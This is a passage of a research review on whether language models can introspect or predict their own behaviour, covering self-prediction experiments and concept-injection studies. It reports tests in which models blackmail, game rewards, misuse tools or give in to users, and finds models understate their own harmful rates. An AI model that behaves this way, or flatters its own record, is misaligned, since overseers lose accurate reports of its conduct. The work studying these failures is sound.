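In another experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary questions. This training included no questions about what the model would say. It also changed the model's answers to questions outside the training set. If the model used to continue a list with "Somalia" but now continued it with "China", its prediction of that word's second letter should change from "o" to "h". On questions where the answer had changed, the predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

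This test resembles one by Kim and colleagues, who edited a fact in one direction and checked whether the answer in the reverse direction also changed. If GPT-4o had only memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have stayed the same. They changed, so at least some of them must depend on weights that also produce its answers. However, models lost the ability to predict themselves after training on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers.

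### Computing the answer without writing it

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation, in which the model computes the answer it would give and then computes the requested property from it, without writing the answer down. In their example, which quotes the text "Near the summits of Mount", earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji" and later layers might extract its second letter, "u". They did not look inside a network to check this.

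Left-to-right training should make this easy for the first word of an answer and progressively harder for later words. A left-to-right model computes a prediction for the next token at every position anyway, so a representation of "Fuji" might already be available when it reads the question about the second letter. For later words, the model normally relies on what it has written. At temperature 0, it produces an answer in these steps:

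w₁ = the most probable first word, given the question

w₂ = the most probable second word, given the question and w₁

w₃ = the most probable third word, given the question, w₁ and w₂

If each word is one token, these steps take three passes through the network. To name w₃ straight away, a model must make all three choices in one pass, which has a fixed number of layers.

To predict a word in its own answer, a model needs more than the frequency of each word at that position. In the small language from the first section, half of all texts end in b and half in c. But at temperature 0, a left-to-right model always writes ab, because a is the more probable first token and b is the more probable token after a. To predict the b, the model must first determine that its answer will start with a.

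The models' failures fit this account. Even after training, GPT-4o predicted the third word of its reply no better than if it had always guessed the most common answer. In earlier experiments, most models also failed to predict the length of a reply, the main character's name in a story of about 500 words, or whether a film review would be positive. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can't simulate so many tokens in one pass.

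The film-review prompt gave little more than a title, a director and a country, and told the model to express either strong approval or strong disapproval. If the model had chosen between them at the outset, it would not have needed to simulate the whole review to predict the verdict. Its failure to predict the verdict might also mean that it had not yet chosen when it started to write, or that it had chosen but could not report the choice. Either is possible, since the experiments on latent planning found both planning and improvisation in models.

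All the models in these tests write from left to right. A right-to-left model should have the opposite difficulty, since it writes its last word first, but until one is tested, the results can't show that direction is the cause.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) repeated the training on four newer models. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a property of its own answer on kinds of questions left out of training.

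| Model | Guessing the most common answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Two of these models did much better than guessing before any training. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that training works well because the network already represents what its next reply will be like, so training only has to connect that information to the output. The same training barely improved the models' predictions of how they tend to behave across many situations, tendencies that the network may not represent in any single pass.

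Self-simulation can also be described more simply. Training may well have taught the models to ignore the words "Suppose you were asked". They would then be answering "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?", which requires two steps of reasoning but no thought about oneself. But the list has no correct next country, so the answer depends on the model's own arbitrary choice, and another model can't work it out from knowledge of the world. This counts as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, because the definition doesn't specify how a model gets the information.

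### The first, second and third words

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models creative writing tasks and asked them to predict the first, second or third word of their own answers. The models had no special training for this, could not write out their reasoning, and had to match the word exactly. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, scored highest at 60.4%, and GPT-4o scored 55.8%. Hermes 4, with 405 billion weights, scored lowest at 38.2%.

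If models predict their answers by self-simulation, their accuracy should fall from the first word to the third. The benchmark's main results don't show whether it does, because they give each model a single score for all positions. Llama's 60.4% could mean about 60% at every position, or 95% on the first word and 43% on each of the next two. In the second case, the model would be good at predicting its first word but much worse at looking ahead.

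The first word is also a weak test of self-prediction, because the model can get it right by starting to answer the task. The second and third words are sometimes easy because the model often uses the same opening. A model that often begins stories with "Once upon a time" could learn that "upon" and "a" are good guesses. Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which different models gave different responses, but two very different stories can share an opening. The scores would be easier to interpret if they were compared with the scores from always guessing the most common word at each position.

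In a smaller experiment, they studied how this ability might arise without training in self-prediction. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on 500 questions to put randomly assigned words first or second in its answers. Afterwards, the model was better at naming these words in reply to questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not been trained on. For the first word, the model may just have been giving the reply it had learned for that question. This explanation is less obvious for the second word, which the model had learned to write only after another word.

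The benchmark also tested whether models could predict the decisions they would reach after long, step-by-step written reasoning. For each of 196 ethical dilemmas, a model estimated how likely it was to choose each of two actions. The researchers compared the model's actual conclusions with these predictions and with the probabilities it gave when it answered immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual conclusions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they reason.

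A model could get this result just by being less certain. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are equal and is especially large when a confident prediction turns out wrong. Suppose a model ends up at 70% for one action after reasoning, but gives it 95% when answering at once. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) ≈ 0.32

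Predicting 50% for every dilemma would give a divergence of only 0.08 here, without using any information about the model. A fair test would have to show that the model's predictions are better than this constant guess.

### Similarity to oneself

Across all four of the benchmark's tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Llama and GPT-4o. Models with similar training tend to behave similarly, and every model is most similar to itself. A model might therefore be its own best predictor without having any special access to itself.

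Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for similarity between models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in their random starting points. If a model has access to itself beyond this similarity, its statements should match its own behaviour better than they match the behaviour of a nearly identical model.

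They first used pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the models questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model, using 294 sentence pairs on which the models were not nearly unanimous.

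The correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. They were higher between similar models, but a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than expected from this similarity. A second experiment, in which the models chose the better of two words to continue a text, gave the same result. The texts ranged from Wikipedia and news articles to nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

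The second experiment matters for the question of direction because it concerns only the next word. A left-to-right model computes that word's probability in a single pass, so these failures can't come from having to simulate several words. Without training, a model may use this probability when writing but not when answering a question about what it would write.

These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who also found little self-prediction before training. Song and colleagues cite that training and the lack of a control for similarity as possible reasons for the different outcomes, and acknowledge that larger models might do better. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and are not near-twins. Binder and colleagues also tested two models from one company, and found that GPT-4 predicted its own answers correctly 49.6% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted them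 correctly about 36% of the time. But two models from one company can differ in many ways. A better test would be to train two near-twins to predict the same model, which neither study did.

The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour shows that the predictions depend on the model's current weights, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because the changed model is still more similar to itself than to its earlier version.

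If models simulate themselves, a near-twin should predict a model's answers almost as well as the model itself does, because it would compute almost the same answers. If the model then had no advantage over its near-twin, that would count against a special channel for self-knowledge, but not against self-simulation. The low correlations within single models are stronger evidence against self-simulation, though only for untrained models on these tasks.

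*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to each model's privileged access to its own learned internal abstractions, which other models lack. It argues that these results do not show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes information.

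*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. The paper cites Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. But predicting the second letter of a one-word answer hardly seems to meet this standard, since an outsider who can run the model can ask the question and read the letter. Self-prediction would save computation mainly when the answer is long, and Binder and colleagues found that it failed in those cases.

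## Predicting one's own conduct

Predicting the second letter of an answer has little practical use. Developers want to know whether a model will give in to a user who is wrong, lie under pressure, game a reward or misuse a tool, and they can't test it in every situation it will meet. If models could predict this behaviour, developers could ask them. All the models in this section write from left to right, so the studies show how well models predict themselves but not whether writing in that direction limits them.

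### Asking a model how it behaves

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and harmful acts such as blackmail. They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often a model showed the tested behaviour in each. For example, one evaluation tested whether a model gives in to pushback, with academic subjects as the conditions. The model answered a multiple-choice question, the user insisted on a different option, and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

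They then asked the model to predict these rates and computed the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0. The test had 12 entries. Six were small and medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

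| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | +0.35 |
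| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions were almost worthless. Llama 3.3, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject. Showing the models the exact items improved their predictions, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general rather than about themselves.

A model might answer the general question by imagining what it would do itself. That question and the one about itself would then give similar results even if the model had privileged access to its own behaviour. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers about itself with the behaviour of every model tested. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the other models' behaviour, so they contained very little specific to the model giving them.

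This comparison is more informative than the +0.35 in the table, which comes from averaging several models' answers. Averaging cancels some individual errors, so it would improve the predictions even if each model predicted its own behaviour slightly better than the other models predicted it. The +0.53 comes from measurements rather than answers, and shows how much of the behaviour the models share.

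Models given their own track records showed no special self-knowledge either. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, made better predictions (+0.28) than the models themselves (+0.19). In a further test, the models predicted no better from their own records than from each other's.

### When there is little to know

A low correlation can also result from noisy measurements. Suppose a model gives in on 30% of questions in a subject and is tested on 20 of them. The measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. If the true rates vary between subjects by about the same amount, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation and excluded cases where it was below 0.71. In the median case, the correlation for a model's predictions from the exact items was 27% of the ceiling.

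If all models behave alike, a model has nothing to know about itself in particular. It can predict its own accuracy on law questions from how hard law questions are for any model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the predictable variation as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. With a correlation of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.85, for example, the share is about 0.05. The table shows the results for six evaluations, with both kinds of answer based on the exact items.

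| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Answer about itself | Answer about agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Reward hacking (choosing an answer it thinks wrong for more points) | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| Passing airline customers to human staff | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
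| Breaking the airline's policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 |

The first two rows provide almost no evidence about privileged access, because the models hardly differ. The other four are better tests, and their results are mixed. In both airline evaluations, the question about the model itself did better by 0.20. But other models' answers about themselves did about as well there (+0.21 and +0.24), and each correlation is based on only seven conditions. The models also saw only the start of these long conversations, so their predictions may be poor partly because the rest is hard to foresee.

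Demographic bias is probably the fairest test, because the models differ a lot and the prompt contains everything they need. The two questions did equally well. The models' answers about themselves contained some information that other models' behaviour did not, with a remaining correlation of +0.15, but a model could get that information by reading the items well.

Correlation can't measure whether a model is right to predict that it will never do something. Given only a description, every model predicted that it would never misuse a tool. GPT-5.5 was right, because it never misused one in any of the ten test conditions. Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude this result because its behavior didn't vary. Their negative finding therefore applies only to models that sometimes misbehave, and do so more in some conditions than in others.

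### A flattering bias

The wording of the question more clearly affected how high the predictions were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. They also predicted higher accuracy for themselves on academic questions, so they were not simply choosing lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results.

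However, asking models about agents in general doesn't always produce a more accurate answer. When given a description and asked about their own reward hacking, the models understated their rate by an average of 2 points, but the rate they gave for agents in general was 31 points too high.

More explicit questions could make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted a reward-hacking rate of 75%, but predicted 0% once the prompt described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points. The researchers also tried a survey technique for sensitive topics, in which the model reports only how many of the behaviours on a list it would show, but this didn't improve the predictions.

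### Predicting the effect of an edit

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked narrower questions, such as whether a specific edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When shown both the original and edited prompts in a separate conversation, each model predicted that its answer would stay the same.

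The benchmark has nine kinds of question about mathematics, code, safety and fairness. Some ask how likely the model is to answer correctly, or which part of a prompt affects its answer most. A model whose answers rarely change could score well by always predicting "no change", so Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, from the model's score. They call the difference skill. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147.

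Zeng and colleagues describe the models' skill of 0.147 as far from the ceiling of 1, but the real ceiling is lower. If the simple rule scores 0.75, even a perfect predictor has a skill of only 0.25. The measured behaviour is also noisy. In one coding example, they used five attempts to determine whether a model normally uses a loop. A model that uses one 40% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of using one in most of the five attempts. The models may therefore be closer to the best achievable skill than 0.147 suggests.

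Zeng and colleagues also developed a training method in which a second model proposes edits intended either to change the target model's answer or to leave it the same. The method tests each edit on the target model and sends failed ones back for revision. Reinforcement learning then rewards the target model for correctly predicting the edits' measured effects. This raised average skill in Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models, and training on one kind of question often helped with others. Training the models to imitate correct predictions did not transfer reliably.

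The improvement doesn't show that the models gained privileged access, because after training, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself did. Qwen and GPT-OSS had an advantage in predicting themselves on one task, but this pattern was not consistent. On this point, the benchmark results match Blandfort and Pawar's.

### Explanations that follow behaviour

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that a model can use information about itself. They gave an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as "Hint: A", then asked whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, to what. In two similar tasks, an instruction might affect how the model judged people in Reddit stories or whether it refused a request. Before training, the model gave correct explanations only 14 to 18% of the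 time.

The researchers trained the model on correct explanations of its original behaviour. This has an awkward side effect, because training also changes how the model behaves and so makes some of the explanations out of date. To limit the change, they used the loss

loss = −ln p(explanation) + λ × D(original answers, current answers)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets how strongly training discourages a change in the answers.

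The model's behaviour still changed on some questions, so the explanation that matched its training data was wrong about what it now did. No training example had described the new behaviour, but the model favoured the explanation that matched it 79% of the time on the questions with hints, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals.

The model may have learned to work out its answer without the hint and report the result. This procedure gives the right explanation for most training examples as long as the behaviour hasn't changed much, and it adjusts automatically when the behaviour changes. When the researchers set λ to zero, the behaviour changed much more and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new, which also fits this hypothesis.

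In another experiment, Guo and colleagues rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. The model's explanations followed its current behaviour when at least 70% of the training explanations matched it, but not when 60% or fewer did. They also changed the network's internal activity at many positions. Changes that shifted the answer usually shifted the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ at zero. They acknowledge that an experiment with different learning rates does not fit their account.

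One of their controls comes close to the near-twin test that the earlier studies of self-prediction lacked. Starting from the original Qwen model, they trained a second copy to behave like the first trained model and to explain that model's behaviour. The copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. The copy also explained its own behaviour better than the first model's, which it had been trained to explain. One would expect these results from self-simulation, without a separate channel for self-knowledge.

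The explanations also tracked changes in the model's behaviour after new training. When the model learned to answer nonsense questions without any training in explaining those answers, its explanations were correct 90.5% of the time. In another test, training on warm, empathetic dialogue changed how the model responded to hints, and its explanations changed to match. Developers might therefore use such explanations to notice unintended effects of later training. But Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so their results don't show that one model can learn to explain its behaviour in general.

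### Whether the findings conflict

In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the prompt contains the question the model would have to answer, so the model can work out its answer and report it. A model given only a description of a type of situation has no specific question to answer. To predict that it gives in on 30% of law questions, for example, it would have to know the combined result of many separate runs.

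This explains why predictions from descriptions fail, but not why predictions from the exact items did no better than those from the general question. One difference is that most of Blandfort and Pawar's results come from models with no training in self-prediction. Qwen also explained itself poorly before Guo and colleagues trained it.

When Blandfort and Pawar trained models with the method of Binder and colleagues, Llama's correlation on the exact items rose only from +0.45 to +0.50, and a Qwen model's from +0.23 to +0.24. But this training concerned features such as the second word of a reply, not whether the model would give in to a user. A more direct test would train a model on pushback with the method of Guo and colleagues, then compare its average prediction for each subject with its answers about agents in general, but neither study did this.

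Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on their own measured rates, and the models learned to predict how much more often they endorse a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" rather than "no". The researchers write that Llama's predictions partly described its behaviour before training, but in their table the predictions correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74). Qwen's predictions correlate more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new (0.85). The experiment therefore neither clearly supports nor contradicts the finding that explanations follow current behaviour. The training also did not broadly improve the models' results on the four evaluations used to compare them before and after it.

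### From answers to actions

A model that predicts its replies accurately may still behave differently as an agent, when a surrounding program lets it use tools and act over many steps. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise safety tests that describe a situation and ask a model to judge it or choose what to do.

In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice the news among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself. It could also take many small steps, see the result of each and change its plan. The surrounding program might give it a memory and prompt it to reason, which could lead it to a different decision.

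Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. These studies directly support their argument, though they call the evidence preliminary. Much of their other evidence shows that agents are more capable than plain models, or that small changes in wording alter a model's answers. These findings make a mismatch between a model's answers and its actions plausible but don't measure it.

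Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions of their own conduct with their actual conduct in one set of scenarios, in which a model reads a company's emails and may resort to blackmail or other harmful acts. Even with all the emails in the prompt, the models nearly always predicted that they would never do such things. For the models that sometimes did, the predicted rate was on average 33 percentage points too low.

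The researchers also had another model turn short descriptions of these situations into new scenarios, which the tested models then acted out. Behaviour in the new scenarios correlated at +0.56 with behaviour in the original ones, far better than any way of asking the models what they would do. But the correlation averaged only +0.14 across the nine evaluations, so acting out a scenario isn't a reliable substitute for testing the original situation.

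Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may be valid for some risks in ordinary chat. For agents, they recommend tests in realistic environments and suggest checking each test on models that developers have trained to misbehave. If a test can't identify those models, a good result on it is no evidence that an agent is safe.

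## Looking back at what was written and why

Users usually ask why a model wrote something after it has written it. By then, a left-to-right model has two records of what happened: the text so far, including its own output, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computed at each earlier position. The program stores the parts of the activations that attention needs, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Because of the causal mask, later positions can read these stored activations but can't change them.

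The activations can contain information that the text doesn't. Before Claude wrote the second line of its couplet about the carrot, it represented both "rabbit" and "habit", but only "rabbit" appeared in the poem. If a user then asked which other rhymes it had considered, Claude might retrieve "habit" from its stored activations, which would be introspection. It might also give the same answer without introspection, by guessing a plausible rhyme from the finished couplet, as any reader could.

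In ordinary use, researchers can't tell whether a model's report relies on the text or on the activations, because the same text always produces the same activations in a given network. So they change the activations and keep the text the same. If the report changes, the text can't be the reason.

### Judging the temperature of a sentence

One test is about the temperature T, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens without changing the network. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. After "So long and thanks for", the model gave "that" a probability of 0.08. The program would pick it about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 15% at a temperature of 2.

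The network can't observe the sampling temperature directly, because the program applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. But the network could compare its text with its earlier predictions, and many improbable tokens would suggest a high temperature.

In their paper on privileged self-access, Song and colleagues asked two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. Each model then judged sentences by all four. The models judged their own sentences no better than other models could, and no better than chance.

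A network can contain the relevant information without using it in such a report. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a Llama model with 70 billion weights represents how surprising each token was, given its own earlier predictions. Changing this representation changed how confident its next predictions were. (The introspective acceptance rate, which compares the probabilities a model gives its tokens when writing and when re-reading, measures something else, since it involves no report.)

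### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could report a change to their activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for prompts about other words, which left a pattern representing bread. Adding this pattern to the model's activations makes it more likely to talk about bread. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

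At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the production Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injected concept.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. In one reply, the model denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state. It remarked that this was odd and changed its answer, but anyone reading the reply could have drawn the same conclusion.

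An injection might also just make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey found no such effect on Opus 4.1's answers to unrelated questions, but smaller models can have this problem. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injections made a Llama model with 8 billion weights more likely to say "yes" both when asked about injected thoughts and when asked a factual question whose answer was "no", by almost the same amount.

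Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as one of its own states, instead of just turning an impulse to say "bread" into the word. The experiment gives only indirect evidence for this last condition. A pattern for bread doesn't itself supply the answer "yes", so some further processing must connect the two.

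Lindsey's injection continued while the model answered, so the model could have been responding to a present disturbance without looking back. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before questioning the model. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a fixed exchange between a user and the model, and injected a concept only while the activations for that exchange were being computed and stored. Any later sign of the concept had to come from those stored activations.

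When they only asked about an injection, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a transformer can read its earlier activations, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. They could also partly recover which of nine concepts they had injected by reading the model's provisional answer from a layer near the end of the network. With the most favourable prompt, that answer was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

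These results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The same explanation reduced a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. With some prompts, the injection also changed Qwen's answers to tricky factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than its answers about the injection. The stored activations clearly influenced what the model said, but its "yes" did not reliably show that someone had changed them.

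### Asking whether the model meant a word

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell if it meant to write a word. Claude read a sentence and had to reply with the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude usually called it an accident.

But when Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" at the earlier sentence, before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting the pattern for another word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the "bread" pattern after the reply, even though the text was the same in every case.

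If Claude had answered only by self-simulation, working out from the sentence alone what it would have said, planting "bread" in its earlier activations should have made little difference. But the activations it consulted didn't necessarily contain a plan to say "bread". A general association with bread might be enough to make the word look expected.

When Claude accepted the word, it also invented a reason for thinking of bread, though the real reason was the injection. A model can therefore use its stored activations to judge whether it meant to write something and still make up its reason for writing it.

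Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a similar experiment on Llama without adding an artificial pattern. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and they started the model's answer with "Haggis is". After the model completed the answer, they asked it whether someone else had written the beginning. Across five topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had.

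The researchers then replaced the stored activations of the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. On four topics the probability fell below 0.01, and on the fifth it fell to 0.16. The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, so the model must have compared the answer with those activations just before giving its verdict. The opposite replacement could make the model disown an answer that it had chosen freely.

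Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the activations at the question store the topic the model intends to discuss. But these activations also represent the user's request. After the replacement, the model in effect has a request to describe haggis, and any reader would expect the answer to start with "Haggis is". Lindsey's experiment on Claude is less open to this objection, because it added an unrelated concept to the sentence instead of substituting a different request.

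### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first of Lindsey's experiments on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The table gives the ranges across layers, counting only replies that made sense.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
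| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it.

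When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but for injections at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also appeared later in its replies than wrong ones. They conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and name the right concept only because the injection steers them towards it.

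A model can name a concept without having detected it. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), evaluators injected concepts into Mamba-3 and Nemotron and wrote the start of each model's reply, including the claim to detect a thought. The injected concept was then Nemotron's most probable next word in 93 of 99 cases, and Mamba-3's in 49 of 101.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the detection rates. With zero false alarms in 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. In one setting, the injection also made Qwen claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. But at the layers Lederman and Mahowald consider most reliable, Qwen reported injections more often than it gave such false answers.

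### Altered activations and unusual prompts

In Lindsey's experiment, a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual, because the only unusual trials were those with an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often detected real injections and rarely reported one on ordinary trials, but they also frequently reported injections when only the prompt was unusual.

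This isn't entirely a mistake, since such a prompt does change what the network represents, and the only other possible answer was that nothing had happened. In a fairer version, the models could choose between no change, a change to the prompt and a change to the activations. Llama did little better than chance and favoured a change to the activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had changed.

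Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well, so the models may not have needed access to their activations.

Introspection in their strong sense requires a separate representation of the model's own states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold, and the report would be accurate even though the program doesn't monitor itself in this sense. They claim only that an accurate report can't establish that a model has this ability, not that models lack it.

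### How the network detects an injection

Studies of the network itself answer part of this criticism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traces how a 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model detects injected concepts. Some features in the model's later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, which suppress the "no" features and allow the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the strongest "no" features to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

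For pairs of easily detected concepts, adding the difference between their activity patterns to the network and adding its exact opposite both triggered detection 23.3% of the time. This could not happen if detection depended on a single direction in the network's activity, so a simple push towards "yes" can't fully explain detection.

Training after the initial next-token stage seems to matter for this kind of detection. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the finished model, trained refusal behavior hides part of the ability. Removing the activity behind refusals raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

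This mechanism is still a detector of unusual activity, so it doesn't rule out the confusion that Singh and colleagues found. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define introspection.

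In their own experiment, the model can't just answer "yes". It sees ten labelled words and has to say which one the researchers altered internally, or that they altered none. The text stays the same, and only the first token of the answer counts. On average, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models found the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so they would probably be lower for concepts chosen arbitrarily.

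Zou and colleagues traced the choice of position to one or two attention heads in each model. These heads read the stored activations just after the altered word. When the researchers made them attend to a different position, the models most often named that position instead. This is direct evidence that a left-to-right model can use the activations it stored at a particular earlier position to answer a question about that position.

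However, a model may need very little self-knowledge to find the position of an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) made an injection at one of nine sentences in an OLMo model with 32 billion weights. Early in training, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the network's activity 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. By the end of basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier also did better than chance on networks with random weights, so an injection leaves a detectable trace before a model has learned anything.

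### From detecting a change to giving a reason

The experiments show that a left-to-right model's report can depend on its stored activations, and that the text alone can't explain some correct reports. But most of the experiments involve large, artificial changes. A user who asks why a model gave some advice wants to know which of many ordinary computations mattered, and a model that can locate an injected concept may be unable to answer that.

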